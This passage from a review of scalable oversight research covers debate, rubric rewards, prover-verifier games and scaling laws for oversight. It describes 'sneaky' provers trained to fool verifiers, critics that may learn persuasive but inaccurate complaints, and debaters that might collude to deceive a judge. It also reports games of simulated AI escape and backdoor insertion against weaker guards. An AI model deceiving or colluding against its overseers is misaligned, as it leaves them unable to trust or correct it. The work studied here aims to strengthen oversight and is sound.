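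Debate helped only when the critic was both better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and had its claims checked by the judge. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no real advantage and the judge mostly stopped checking. The gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed under the two versions of consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached after a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to show which condition mattered more, or whether both reflect more capable models.

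Where debate worked, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so roughly the critic's competence, not the judge's, set the limit. Later speeches had no measurable effect, so the result supports a single written critique as much as debate. The study doesn't show what would happen with critics that had learned to mislead, because Elasky and colleagues didn't train a policy on the verdicts and let the critics argue for whichever side they thought right.

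### Criteria written in advance

Experts can also help before there is any output to judge, by writing the rubric that an AI judge applies. In a simple version,

reward = total weight of the requirements met / total weight of all requirements

An answer that meets requirements with weights of 5 and 2 but misses one with a weight of 3 earns 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats training on known answers as a special case of this scoring, in which the only requirement is that the answer matches the known one.

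Training on criteria can improve a model, as the higher HealthBench scores in the rubric experiments suggested. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that rewarded a model using known answers for closed questions and written criteria for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either reward alone. Other researchers used criteria to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions, which a check of the final answer would have missed.

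When judges rate work against written criteria, much of the limit moves to the competence of whoever writes them. This can still be an improvement, because an expert can spend days on a list, ask colleagues what is missing, and apply it to thousands of outputs. Some criteria also take little expertise to write. For example, anyone can require a program to finish within a second without knowing how to make it do so.

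Other requirements reflect their author's own theory of good work, which may be as mistaken as the Go experts' view of move 37. If the list leaves out a quality that matters, the policy's answers may lose it. The list also needs revision as the policy's answers improve. Elasky and colleagues note that people trying to fix unreliable AI judges often bring back human experts to design the criteria.

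### Answers trained to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) began by showing why this might be necessary. They rewarded a model only for getting grade-school mathematics problems right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

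The researchers then trained a larger model, the prover, alongside a much smaller verifier that learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded the prover for solutions that convinced the verifier. These had to be correct in one role and wrong in the other, which the researchers call "sneaky". After each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions.

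The verifiers became harder to fool, and contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. But the prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that researchers call a legibility tax. In a pilot study with some design flaws, contractors also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the method may produce a model that is better at fooling people.

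The method worked when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

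These contractors could presumably have checked grade-school mathematics with more time, so the experiment is better evidence about judging under time pressure than about judging work beyond one's competence. It also required known answers, which most tasks that depend on human ratings don't have. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to RLHF, contractors' accuracy did not change significantly.

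The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains another to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. The rewritten solutions appeared more legible and the system's accuracy didn't fall, but the researchers haven't yet tested the solutions with human judges.

### How the odds change with the skill gap

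All these methods ask a weaker judge to oversee a stronger system, and the gap may keep growing. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get something past it. If their Elo ratings at the game are E_G and E_H, then

P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. But these ratings measure skill at one particular game, and some games favour the guard. Suppose a game gives the guard a 300-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating at the game. If the opponent is 400 points stronger in general ability, the guard is only 100 points behind at the game and wins 36% of the time.

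Developers might do better in two stages, using the guard to oversee a model of intermediate strength and then that model to oversee the strongest one. If the intermediate model were halfway between the other two in strength, the guard in each stage would be 100 points ahead and win 64% of the time. Both stages have to succeed, so the overall chance is 0.64², or about 41%. Three equal stages would lower it to 38%. If the game didn't favour the guard at all, two stages would have a 6% chance of success, compared with 9% for one.

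Engels and colleagues had language models play four such games against one another and measured the models' general ability by their Chatbot Arena ratings. They estimate that, with a gap of 400 points and the best number of stages, oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in a simulated AI escape, 10.0% in a search for backdoors in code, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is close to the 50% that a judge would get by choosing at random.

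More encouragingly, judges of debates about common misconceptions did better as their general ability rose, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On another set of questions, however, the ability of judges and debaters made little difference. In the backdoor game, stronger models did better mostly because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot. All the opponents were models instructed to play a part, so the percentages poorly predict how well people would oversee a policy in training.

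### Assistants that share the policy's mistakes

An assistant trained on much the same text as the policy may have the same misconceptions. CriticGPT, for example, started from the same model as the versions of ChatGPT that its developers compared it with. If the assistant misses a mistake for the same reason that the policy made it, a judge who would have been suspicious without help may be reassured when the assistant reports no problems. Training can then make the mistake more common.

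An assistant can also mislead the judge. A critic trained to win approval may learn to write persuasive complaints instead of accurate ones. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which would remove the rivalry that debate depends on.

Planting flaws is one defence, because it lets developers measure what an assistant misses without relying on the judge's opinion. But McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs differed considerably from natural ones. Their code samples were also short, and they didn't investigate bugs spread across many lines. An assistant could catch the planted flaws and still miss those that the model being trained learns to produce later, so developers would need to keep planting new kinds of flaw as training continues.

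Developers can also use an assistant from a different family of models. This should help if the two models' mistakes are mostly independent, but the finding that nine leading AI judges were worth about two independent votes suggests that they share many mistakes.

Another defence is for judges to accept only criticisms they can check. If a critic claims that a particular input crashes a program, the judge can run the program with that input and needn't trust the critic. This protects him from false complaints if he checks them, which the gpt-oss judge often didn't do. It doesn't help him find flaws that the critic never mentions.
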